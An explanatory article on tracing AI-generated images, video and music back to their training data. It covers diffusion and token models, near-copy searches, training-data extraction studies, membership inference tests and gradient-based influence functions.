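# Tracing the origins of AI-generated images, video and music

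## How generators make images, video and music, and what can be traced

Tracing the origins of an AI-generated image, video or piece of music means working out what it came from. A generator is a computer model that learns from a large collection of existing works, called its training set, and then produces new works on request, usually from a short written description called a prompt. An output can be traced to works in the training set, to the steps the generator took to produce it, and to the earlier models and automated processes that shaped the generator. How much can be traced depends on how the generator works. Artists trace outputs to claim payment or support a legal complaint, and developers do it to catch copies before a customer does.

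Most generators of images and video are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps. Diffusion is the dominant method for turning text into images, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), though some image models predict a picture piece by piece and others combine the two methods. Both methods are common in music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) sorts most current systems into two groups, one that applies diffusion to compressed sound and one that predicts a track as a sequence of small coded pieces.

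### Training a diffusion model

Developers train a diffusion model by spoiling works with noise and adjusting a neural network until it can undo the damage. Take one training work x, say a photograph stored as a long list of numbers, with its caption c. The training program draws random noise ε of the same size, multiplies it by a noise level σ and adds it to the photograph. The network N receives the noisy photograph, the noise level and the caption, and outputs a prediction of the noise. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction, averaged over works, noise draws and noise levels:

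loss = average of ‖ε − N(x + σε, σ, c)‖²

After each small batch of works, the program shifts all the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network that predicts the noise also predicts the clean work, because subtracting σ times the predicted noise from the noisy input gives an estimate of x. The caption matters most when the noise is heavy, because a grey blur could have come from almost any image, and a caption such as "a red bicycle" greatly narrows the possibilities. Some models use flow matching, in which the network learns a slightly different target, the direction of the straight line from the noise to the work. Modrzejewski and colleagues place flow matching and noise prediction in the same family.

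Most large generators add the noise to a compressed version of each work, called its latent, rather than to pixels or sound samples. A separate network, the encoder, turns the work into this much shorter list of numbers, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pictures or sound. *TRUEMUSE* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives the loss for text-to-music models in this form, with the latent in place of the work and the output of a text encoder in place of the caption. In video, the latent usually covers a run of frames, so one step refines the whole clip.

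### From a seed to a finished work

Generation runs the process in reverse. The program starts from pure noise, at a level high enough to hide any training work, and reduces the noise in steps to zero (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022, *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*). At each level, the network estimates the clean work, and the program moves the current noisy version part of the way towards that estimate. In the simplest scheme, a step from level σ to a lower level σ′ covers the fraction (σ − σ′)/σ of the distance to the estimate. Karras and colleagues needed 35 runs of the network to make one small picture.

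The network receives the prompt at every step. Many systems also amplify the prompt's effect by running the network once with the prompt and once without, then multiplying the difference between the two predictions by a weight greater than 1. A higher weight makes the outputs match the prompt more closely and vary less.

Karras and colleagues point out that the starting noise is the only source of chance in the deterministic version of this procedure. A computer produces that noise from a single number, the seed, so the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed gives the same output. Other versions add fresh noise along the way, and the seed must determine that noise too for the output to be repeatable. Repeatability lets an investigator experiment on a single output by changing one thing, keeping the rest the same, and attributing any difference to that change.

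If someone claims that a track came from a certain model, prompt and seed, anyone with the same model and settings can test the claim by generating the track again. The seed has to come from a record made when the track was first generated. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a procedure called inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from an existing recording to recover a noise pattern from which the model can regenerate it, with some error. People also use inversion to edit recordings that no model made, so a match from recovered noise is weak evidence that the model produced the work.

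### Models that predict tokens

An autoregressive music model builds a track from tokens, which are coded pieces drawn from a fixed list. A codec, again an encoder with a decoder, converts sound to tokens and back. Modrzejewski and colleagues give figures for MusicGen, an openly released model from 2023. Its codec divides each second of sound into 50 frames and represents each frame with four tokens, each from a table of 2,048 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and the other three correct it. One second of music therefore takes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip takes 6,000.

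To generate, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and everything so far, and the program draws one at random. Here too, a seed can make the draws repeatable. MusicGen staggers its four streams so that each step yields one token of each, which reduces the 30-second clip to 1,503 steps. Each token belongs to a particular moment of the track, so an investigator can find the steps that produced, for example, the third second. Denoising steps can't be matched to moments this way, because each one changes the whole excerpt at once. In some newer systems, a token model generates an outline of the song and a diffusion model renders the sound.

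### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

The loss above has an exact minimum, and for a finite training set mathematicians can write it down. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the formula for a model without prompts. For a noisy input u at noise level σ, the best possible estimate of the clean work is a weighted average of the training works x₁, x₂ and so on:

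estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖u − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

and the weights add up to 1. Works close to the noisy input get large weights and distant works get small ones, and the smaller σ is, the more sharply the weights favour the nearest work.

Suppose the training set holds just two "images", each a single number, −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.2. At noise level 1, the weights are about 0.40 for −1 and 0.60 for +1, so the estimate, which is their weighted average, is 0.20. It falls between the two images because the noise is too strong to tell which one is underneath. At very high noise, the estimate is near 0, the average of the training set. At noise level 0.3, the weights are about 0.01 and 0.99, and the estimate is 0.98. Stepping down from level 0.3 to 0.1 moves the value two thirds of the way to that estimate, from 0.2 to about 0.72. At that point +1 has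 practically all the weight, and the last step lands on +1. If the value had been −0.2, the same steps would have ended at −1.

Real images behave the same way under this formula. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which the closer the noisy image comes to one training image, the larger that image's weight becomes, and the harder the next step pulls towards it. The procedure always ends on a training image. Similarly, the probabilities that best fit a finite collection of token sequences are the frequencies in that collection, so a token model that sampled from them would reproduce sequences from the collection.

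Trained networks produce new outputs only because they do not reach the minimum. Dodson and colleagues measured how copying depends on the amount of training data. They trained one model on 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, and another on 50,000. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Copies made up 92.2% of 256 samples from the model trained on 1,000 images, while none of the samples from the model trained on 50,000 were copies.

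Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, group the proposed reasons why models don't just copy their training images into three families. The network may be too small for the data, its architecture may rule out the exact solution, or the training procedure may stop or steer away before reaching it. They consider the main puzzle largely solved for big models, because the training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set, and developers with large collections stop long before then. They regard what a network learns up to that point as an open question, and their own experiments used at most 16,384 images.

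Kamb and Ganguli give a partial answer for convolutional networks, which compute each part of a picture from a small surrounding area and apply the same rule everywhere. Those two restrictions change the exact minimum. Each patch of the output now moves toward its own training patch, possibly from a different image and a different position, and the result is a mosaic. The formula predicted the outputs of purely convolutional networks image by image, with a median r² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.94 to 0.96 on four collections of small images. For networks with attention, which links distant parts of a picture and is used in most large generators, the median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77. If large generators work even roughly like this, different parts of the same picture come from different works.

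### Three trails of unequal difficulty

Whoever runs the model can save every intermediate state of a generation, and anyone with the seed can reproduce those states. Researchers can also change the steps to test their effects. When Dodson and colleagues replaced the 1,000-image model with the 50,000-image model at only the middle range of noise levels, copying fell from 92.2% to zero. The opposite swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at the highest or lowest noise levels changed almost nothing. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, likewise found that overfitting, a better performance on training images than on unseen ones, appears at intermediate noise levels.

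Tracing a model's lineage depends on documents as much as on measurement. The text encoder, the decoder and the program that wrote the captions may each have had its own training data.

Tracing an output to the training works is the hardest part. An ideal denoiser would be easy to trace because the weights it gives the training works at each step show how much each one contributed, but its outputs are copies and hardly need tracing. A trained network contains no such record. Each training step calculates how a handful of works would change every parameter, then applies the average change. The next step starts from the changed parameters and uses other works. By the end, each parameter holds the sum of all these changes, and the individual changes can't be recovered from it. Even a complete log of the changes would not be enough to establish how much each work contributed, because the change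 a work caused halfway through training depended on the parameters' values at that moment, which every earlier work had helped to set.

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) call this causal entanglement and conclude that completely removing a work's effect from an ordinary model requires retraining it from scratch. Yu and Liu give the same reason why it is difficult to isolate one recording's contribution to a generated track.

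### Resemblance, membership and influence

People who ask whether an output "came from" a certain work may mean any of three things. Resemblance is how alike the two look or sound, whatever the cause. Membership is whether the work was in the training set. Influence is how much the output would have changed if the work had been absent from training. Dai and Gifford define influence precisely by comparing the output with that of a model trained on the same data without the work, using the same prompt and random noise. Any difference is then due to the missing work, apart from uncontrollable chance effects.

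A training image can be the closest match to a generated picture without having much influence on it. Dai and Gifford took a picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks and looked for the closest training image by pixel distance. It was *View of Castel Gandolfo*, by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed the effect of all of Jones's paintings and generated the picture again, it was largely unchanged. With a model trained on only 1,336 artworks, the closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing Campin's works changed the output markedly. The contrast fits a wider pattern called attribution decay, in which the influence of any single source shrinks as the training set grows.

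An output can also resemble a work that was not in the training set. A cover version that the developer never used can sound like a generated track because both derive from the same song. A work outside the training set may also have influenced the output through an earlier model that learned from it. Careful researchers state whether they are claiming resemblance, membership or influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which concerns text, lists the training examples that a model represents as most similar to an output. It expressly does not claim that those examples influenced the output, since that would require estimating what a retrained model would have produced.

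An influence claim must also specify a unit, the portion of the training data that counts as one item. Dai and Gifford allow any division of the data and used single images, all images of one person, and all images by one artist as units. Yu and Liu fine-tuned music models on selected clips to create outputs with known sources. Their unit was a single clip for a melody and three or six clips from different tracks for a musician. The choice of unit can decide the result, because one photograph may make no difference to an output even when the photographer's whole archive does. Dai and Gifford note that treating the entire training set as one unit would make every attribution correct but useless.

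### What access each answer needs

| What the investigator has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The output only | A search for similar works among those within reach. A match shows resemblance and leaves membership open. |
| The output and the training set | A lookup to settle membership, and a ranking of all training works by resemblance. |
| The model's weights (its parameters) | A rerun with the same prompt and seed, and the loss and gradients for any work the investigator holds. With the training set as well, estimates of influence for every work in it. |
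| The training code, the training set and enough computing power | Retraining without a chosen unit, the direct measurement of influence. |

Researchers judge the other methods against retraining, which rarely is practical because it takes so much computation. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* that methods that retrain on many different subsets of the data typically need tens of thousands of runs. Their own method doesn't use a model. It compares patches of a generated image with patches of the training images, using weights of the same exponential form as the ideal denoiser's, and in their tests it performed nearly as well as methods that use gradients. Its drawback is that it gives the same answer for the same image even for two different models trained on the same data.

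*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2025) estimates how an output would change if chosen works were added to or removed from the training set, again with the starting noise fixed. The method requires those works, the trained network's predictions for noisy inputs, and the rate at which those predictions change as the input changes. Scarvelis and Solomon call this black-box access, but a website that returns only finished pictures does not provide it. Yu and Liu use the same term for methods that only compare recordings through a separate music encoder, so an investigator cannot tell from the term alone what to ask for.

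Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the training sets of music models are mostly undisclosed. Of the 22 instrumental text-to-music systems they compare, five have neither a named source nor a licence for their training data.

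## Checking for copies and for works in the training set

An investigator can run two checks before trying to measure influence, and neither requires retraining the model. The first compares an output with the training works to see whether it is a near-copy of any of them, which requires access to the training set or at least to the works suspected of being copied. The second tests whether a given work was in the training set, and is used when the developer keeps that set secret.

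### Searching for near-copies

To search millions of works, a program converts each one to an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes so that similar works get similar lists. The program does the same for the output, scores it against every training work, and passes the best-scoring pairs to a person. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

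Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, compared ten networks for detecting copies on ten collections of images with known matches. One of the best, SSCD, was trained to give an image and its altered versions nearly the same embedding. However, comparing a single embedding per image can miss partial copies. If an output combines a car from one photograph with a tree from an unrelated one, its embedding can't be very close to those of both photographs, because those two aren't close to each other. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also cut the embeddings into chunks, compared the chunks pair by pair and kept the highest score, so that one copied part was enough for a match. Partial copies are still harder to detect than whole ones, according to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026).

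How high a score has to be depends on the picture. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured pixel distances between small generated images and the CIFAR-10 training images. When they accepted only pairs closer than 0.05, nearly all the "copies" were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble many training images equally well. They switched to a relative measure, which, apart from a constant factor, is:

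relative distance = distance to the nearest training image ÷ average distance to the 50 nearest

One generated image of a sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as far from many others, so its ratio was near 1. A generated image that was a real copy was 0.07 from its nearest training image but more than 0.2 from almost all the others, so its ratio was roughly a third. By absolute distance, the sky would have looked like the better match.

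### The extraction studies of 2023

Carlini and colleagues searched the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released image generator, for copies of its training images. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they looked for captions that had produced at least ten nearly identical ones. They then compared these groups with the training images and found 107 near-copies, 94 by a pixel-distance limit and 13 more by eye. Most of the copied images had at least 100 duplicates in the training set.

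The same procedure recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in the training set of Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public. Carlini and colleagues also tried images that had no duplicates and were unlike the rest of the training set. They recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion.

Somepalli and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one picture from each of 9,000 randomly chosen captions. About 170 of the pictures (1.88%) had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image, and above that level they saw a significant amount of copying. Often only an object or a background matched. Adding the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced a particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time.

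The first result counts training images that the model reproduced almost exactly at least ten times in 500 attempts, whereas the second counts outputs that share some content with a training image. Both probably underestimate the total amount of copying, because Carlini and colleagues tried only selected captions, and Somepalli and colleagues searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data.

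A small sample can also miss rare copying. If one output in 1,000 is a copy, a sample of 256, the size Dodson and colleagues used, has about a 77% chance of containing no copies. Carlini and colleagues generated about a million images with 16 models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, and recovered 1,280 different training images.

### Replacing the fixed threshold

A threshold such as 0.5 has no known error rate. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) set one by running the same check on controls, training images that the model does not copy. They started from 61 images that other researchers had already caught Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproducing. For each image, they generated pictures from prompts known to trigger it and took the median SSCD similarity between those pictures and the image. They did the same for 300 control images, using the controls' own captions. The p-value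 of a suspected image is then

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / 301

They sorted the 61 p-values from smallest to largest, found the last position k at which the value was at most 0.05 × k/61, and accepted every image up to that position. If the controls are fair, this keeps the expected share of wrong entries in the accepted list at or below 5%. The procedure accepted 36 of the 61 images. The fixed threshold flagged 39, but only 30 images were on both lists. Part of the difference comes from using the median similarity, which detects typical copying but misses a model that copies once in twenty attempts. When they used the highest similarity instead, for the controls as well, the procedure accepted about 46.

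The choice of controls matters because a test that uses random images as controls can report copying where there is none. Majhi and Bagchi tested whether generated pictures resembled the suspected image more than they resembled random images. On 2,365 images that the model does not copy, this test wrongly reported 596 as copied. A caption describes its own image, so a picture made from the caption will resemble that image more than a random one even if the model has copied nothing.

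A search for copies has to cover every work that might be the source, because comparing an output only with the image whose caption produced it can miss copies. Stable Diffusion 2 copies layouts that many training images share. In the test by Majhi and Bagchi, 1,184 of its 1,576 pictures copied some image on the list of candidates, but comparing each picture only with its own caption's image found none.

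A picture can be accepted as a match without being an exact copy. Of the 1,826 pictures made from the trigger prompts, only 39 matched a training image pixel by pixel, and those 39 came from just five training images. Most of the others repeated a layout.

All these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2, both released in 2022. They don't measure the copying rate of newer or closed generators, which may differ in size, training data and prompt filters.

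### What makes copying more likely

Duplicates in the training set have the clearest effect on copying. In the study by Somepalli and colleagues, the training images in the closest matches appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* identifies model capacity as another factor. It reports that in fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, copying increases with the rank (number of dimensions) of those parameters.

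Small training sets also lead to copying. Majhi and Bagchi trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and drew 500 samples from each model. With 100 training images, 483 of the samples were copies. The number fell to 103 with 500 images, 2 with 1,000 and zero with 2,000. Training the 1,000-image model three times as long raised its count from 2 to 24. Dodson and colleagues, using a different model and definition of a copy, found that 1,000 training images led to copies most of the time, so no particular size is safe in itself.

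Whether a model reproduces a training image also depends on the prompt. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes models that, when given a training image's original caption, return nearly the same image whatever the seed. When Majhi and Bagchi inserted four random words into the trigger prompts, the number of accepted images fell from 36 to 11. An investigator who doesn't know the original caption can therefore miss a copy the model could produce.

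A near-copy of a distinctive photograph is good evidence that the model learned from that photograph or a duplicate, but it doesn't show which copy the developer used. When the match is looser, it is uncertain whether the matched work influenced the output at all, as in Dai and Gifford's example of *View of Castel Gandolfo*.

### Why a low loss is weak evidence

When the developer keeps the training set secret, researchers cannot search it. Instead, they look for a difference in how the model responds to works it was trained on, called members, and to other works. A positive result is evidence that the model was trained on a work, but it cannot identify the source of a particular picture, because every training work is a member no matter what the model generates.

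The simplest test uses the model's loss on a work. Training reduces the loss on the training works, so a work in the training set should have a lower loss than a similar work outside it. But the loss also depends on the work itself. Any competent model can remove noise more easily from a plain blue sky than from a crowded street. These differences between works can easily hide the small reduction due to training.

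Carlini and colleagues measured how much this matters by training 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each image, they checked whether its loss under the target model better fitted its losses under the models trained with it or those trained without it. This test found 71% of the target model's training images when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of other images. Its AUC, the chance that a random training image scores higher than a random image from outside the training set, was 98%, compared with 61% for a plain loss threshold and 50% for guessing.

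Training comparison models is too expensive for a large generator. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025), in *CDI*, put the cost of training Stable Diffusion once at $600,000. They tried four tests that need no extra models on eight diffusion models. At a 1% false positive rate, flagging works at random would find 1% of those in the training set. Each test found between 1% and 2.2% on average, and the best result on any model was 5.57%.

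A test with a 1% false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the works it flags if few of the works tested were in the training set. Suppose a picture agency tests 10,000 works, of which the developer used 100. The test wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 works. If it also finds all 100 used works, 100 of its 199 flags are right. If it finds 71% of them, 71 of 170 are right. If it finds 5.57%, about 6 of 105 are right.

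Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag works that were not used in training but closely resemble works that were. Such a test can show that a model learned from pictures of a certain kind without identifying which ones.

### Pooling the works of one owner

An agency or an artist usually wants to know about a whole collection, and a weak signal becomes useful when averaged over many works. Suppose members score higher than non-members by 0.4 of a standard deviation. Individual scores vary too much for that gap to show reliably whether a single work is a member. But the difference between the average scores of 70 published and 70 unpublished works has a standard error of only √(2/70), or about 0.17. The gap is then 2.4 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in 100 tests.

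CDI, a procedure by Dubiński and colleagues, works on this principle. The owner supplies published works that the developer may have used and unpublished works of the same kind that it could not have used. A neutral party runs all of them through the model and records several signals for each one, such as the loss at ten noise levels and how well the model restores the most important parts of an image after noise has replaced them. A simple classifier learns from some of the works how to combine the signals. It then scores the rest, and a t-test checks whether the published works score higher on average.

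The test reached a p-value below 0.01 with 70 published works in the most favourable case, a model trained on 80,000 captioned images. It needed more works for models with larger training sets, including 2,000 for one trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images. The test still worked on some models when more than half of the suspected works were not in the training set. When none of them were, the average p-value was about 0.4, so the test correctly found no evidence that the collection had been used. A positive result shows that the developer used at least part of the collection, but doesn't identify which works.

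The neutral party needs more access to the model than a public website gives. At a minimum, it must be able to submit an image with a chosen level of noise and read the noise the model predicts, which researchers call gray-box access. Some of the signals also require the model's parameters (white-box access). Without those signals, CDI needs about a third more works.

### Testing a closed generator

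The test is harder when only the finished pictures are available. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026) reports that the many steps of diffusion greatly weaken such black-box tests, and that attempts to strengthen them often assume access to part of the training set.

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SD-MIA, that uses the caption instead. A language model rewrites the suspected image's caption with other words, another style or a changed subject, and the generator makes ten pictures from each version. SD-MIA scores how closely the pictures resemble the suspected image, averages the highest scores, and subtracts the score for the original caption. The idea is that a model trained on the image has linked it to many similar captions, so its pictures stay close to the image when the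 wording changes, but drift away if the image was not in the training set.

SD-MIA had an AUC of 66% to 67% on four versions of Stable Diffusion. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 14% to 18% of the images that were in the training set. For the agency with 10,000 works, it would flag more than 500, of which at most 18 would be correct. Pooling also helped here, raising the AUC above 95% for sets of 30 images. On Infinity, an image model that predicts tokens, the AUC for single images was 59%.

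Qi and colleagues also report that SD-MIA outperformed earlier black-box tests on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. They treated images from LAION, a public collection of web images, as members of the training sets. The developers don't publish those sets, so outsiders can't confirm that the images were in them.

### Comparing unlike with unlike

To measure the error rate of a membership test, researchers need works that were certainly not in the training set. They often use works published after the model was finished, or works from another source. These works then differ from those in the training set in ways unrelated to training, and a test can separate the two groups by those differences alone.

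Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how common this error is. They built crude classifiers that never use the model but still beat the best membership tests on eight published benchmarks. One benchmark took Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after 1 January 2023 as non-members. At a 5% false positive rate, a classifier based only on which words appeared found 94.7% of the members, while the best membership test found 43.2%.

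LAION-MI, a benchmark for image generators, was designed to avoid the problem. Its members and non-members match on average, but the non-members' captions were machine-translated, and some characters, such as the non-breaking space, appeared only in members' captions. Das and colleagues searched the captions for short sequences of characters and identified 8.9% of members with 1% false positives, compared with 2.5% for the best published test.

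Qi and colleagues used LAION-MI for the older versions of Stable Diffusion. For the newer version and the closed systems, they compared LAION images with Flickr photographs from after 1 January 2025. They filtered the two groups to match, and a simple classifier told them apart only 51.8% of the time. This suggests that the groups match on average, but the groups in LAION-MI did too. Because SD-MIA uses captions, remaining differences between the groups' captions could account for part of its success.

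An investigator can check this directly by running the same test, on the same works, against a model trained on entirely different data. Any success against that model must come from differences between the groups of works, so only the improvement over it counts as evidence. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this control for models of tabular data, but the control isn't specific to tables.

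Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, go further and argue that no such test can prove that a model was trained on an ordinary work. Proof would require knowing the false positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag the work if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring this rate would require training such models, which an outsider can't do without the training set and the money.

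Their objection also applies to the unpublished works that CDI relies on. Sketches differ from finished pictures, and publication itself can make a work more familiar to a model. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. The published name would still be more familiar to a model trained on none of the books, because reviews and fan pages mention it. Dubiński and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by taking both groups from the official training and test sets of research collections, which a real owner can't do. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: random marks that the owner hid in the works before publication, watermarks, and a near-copy that the model produces itself. Only the near-copy is available for works already published without a mark.

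### Telling generated images from members

A loss threshold may also misidentify a picture of unknown origin as a training image when it is one of the model's outputs. In *Tracing the Roots*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2024) compared a model's losses on its training images, its own outputs and images from elsewhere, and found that the outputs had the lowest loss. For a model trained on faces, one threshold correctly flagged 85.9% of the training images but also flagged 96.7% of the generated images.

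Floros and colleagues took measurements along the whole denoising trajectory instead of relying on a single loss. At each of 1,000 timesteps, they added noise to the image and recorded the loss and the size of two gradients. One gradient measures how sharply the loss changes when the image changes, and the other when the model's parameters change. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish training images, the model's outputs and images that were neither, using 1,000 examples of each.

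On CIFAR-10, the method classified 71.1% of images correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. In the plain membership test, at a 1% false positive rate, it identified 16.8% of members, compared with 3.3% using the loss at a single timestep. Its results on faces were nearly perfect, but the members and non-members came from different photo collections, and a classifier without access to the model could already tell them apart with an AUC of 94.4%. The CIFAR-10 results are more reliable because the same kind of classifier did little better than chance there.

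The method requires the model's weights and a supply of known training images, and Floros and colleagues tried it only on small research models. It was also unreliable at recognising images from other generators trained on the same data, with accuracy ranging from 3.5% to 91.7% across generators. Its mistakes were useful for finding copies. The classifier mislabelled 1,682 of 30,029 generated images, almost always as members of the training set, and many of these closely resembled real training images. Selecting such images can shorten the list of outputs that a person has to compare with the training set.

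## Scoring training works with gradients

Measuring influence by retraining would take 50,000 runs for CIFAR-10, each leaving out a different image. A formula called the influence function instead uses the finished model alone to predict how the parameters would have differed if one work had been missing. It gives every training work a score for a particular output, and the works with the highest scores are the most likely sources.

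### Deriving the influence function

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, set out the derivation. Training minimises the average loss over N works. Write ℓ(θ, x) for the loss on work x when the parameters are θ. Instead of removing work j all at once, the derivation gradually lowers its weight by subtracting a multiple ε of its loss:

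average loss − ε ℓ(θ, xⱼ)

At ε = 0 this is the original loss, and at ε = 1/N work j is gone.

At the best parameters the gradient is zero, because the pulls of all the works balance. Lowering the weight of work j upsets the balance, and the parameters must move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature matrix H (the Hessian), which records how quickly the gradient changes as each parameter changes. A small move Δθ changes the gradient by HΔθ, so balance returns when HΔθ = ε∇ℓ(θ, xⱼ). Therefore

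Δθ = ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, xⱼ)

Multiplying this move by the gradient of the loss on an output y gives the change in that loss. With ε = 1/N:

influence of work j on y ≈ (1/N) ∇ℓ(θ, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, xⱼ)

The last factor is the gradient for work j, which measures how the work influenced the parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives the change in the parameters if work j were removed, which is larger in directions where the average loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply. The gradient for y converts that change into a change in the output's loss. If the result is positive, the loss on the output would rise without work j, so the work supported the output.

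Take a model with two parameters, p and q, and two training works, A and B:

loss on A = 2(p − 1)² + ½(q − 1)²

loss on B = 2(p + 1)² + ½(q + 1)²

A pulls both parameters towards 1 and B pulls them towards −1, so the average loss is lowest at (0, 0). The curvature there is 4 for p and 1 for q, and the gradient of A's loss is (−4, −1). Multiplying this gradient by H⁻¹ divides its first component by 4 and its second by 1, giving (−1, −1). With N = 2, the formula predicts that removing A moves the parameters to (−½, −½).

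Suppose the gradient of the output's loss is (1, −2). The predicted change in that loss is 1 × (−½) + (−2) × (−½) = ½, so A supported the output. The same calculation gives −½ for B. Multiplying the two gradients without H⁻¹ gives 1 × (−4) + (−2) × (−1) = −2 for A. This has the wrong sign because the steep direction p dominates.

Retraining on B alone would move the parameters to (−1, −1), twice as far as the formula predicts. The prediction is this far off because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight, and here half the training set is removed. If one work were removed from a set of 50,000 with losses of this shape, the prediction would fall short by only one part in 50,000.

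The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Real networks break these assumptions, and developers stop training large generators well before the loss reaches its lowest point. Scarvelis and Solomon cite earlier evidence that influence functions are brittle for neural networks and depend on the network's settings.

### Approximating the curvature

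The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. The small CIFAR-10 model in the experiments by Mlodozeniec and colleagues has 38.3 million parameters, so its matrix would fill nearly 6,000 terabytes at four bytes per entry. That is too large to invert, so practical methods either leave the matrix out or replace it with an approximation built from first derivatives, which they then have to shrink.

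Each training work can be scored using gradients alone, by taking the dot product of its gradient with the output's gradient, or their cosine, which ignores the gradients' lengths. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* that this hardly works. They tested it with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the results the scores predict for random subsets of the training set and the results of models retrained on those subsets. For pictures from a model trained on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and horses, gradient dot products had an LDS of 4.0%, slightly worse than the 5.4% from comparing raw pixels.

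TRAK, originally a method for classifiers, shrinks the gradients. It multiplies each one by a fixed table of random numbers, which compresses tens of millions of entries to, for example, 32,768 while roughly preserving dot products. If φ(x) is the compressed gradient for work x, the basic TRAK score for a diffusion model is

φ(y)ᵀ [φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(x_N)φ(x_N)ᵀ]⁻¹ φ(xⱼ)

The matrix in square brackets takes the place of H and needs only about 4.3 gigabytes. On CIFAR-2, TRAK had an LDS of 15.9%.

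Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the full gradients and simplify the matrix instead, using Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). They ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer, and approximate each block with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have only two million in total. Inverting them is enough to invert the approximated block. The approximation loses any relationship between a layer's inputs and its output gradients.

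K-FAC had a higher LDS than TRAK in every comparison that Mlodozeniec and colleagues made, but it took longer. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 outputs, K-FAC took 35 hours on one graphics processor to compute the curvature and almost 6 more for the training gradients. TRAK took about 15 hours in total.

K-FAC was also less sensitive to the damping factor, a small number that both methods add to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. Without it, directions with almost no curvature would produce enormous scores. TRAK often failed completely when the damping factor was too small. Finding a good value requires retrained models to test against, and an investigator who had those would have less need of the estimate. With K-FAC, almost any sufficiently small value worked.

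### Why the diffusion loss is a poor target

The loss of a diffusion model is an average over noise draws and timesteps, so a gradient from a single draw is a rough estimate of the gradient in the formula. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 was 5.8% with 10 timesteps per image and 15.9% with 100. Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged 250 draws for each CIFAR image. The derivation applies equally to models that predict tokens. Their gradients are easier to compress because a single pass of the network gives the loss for a whole sequence.

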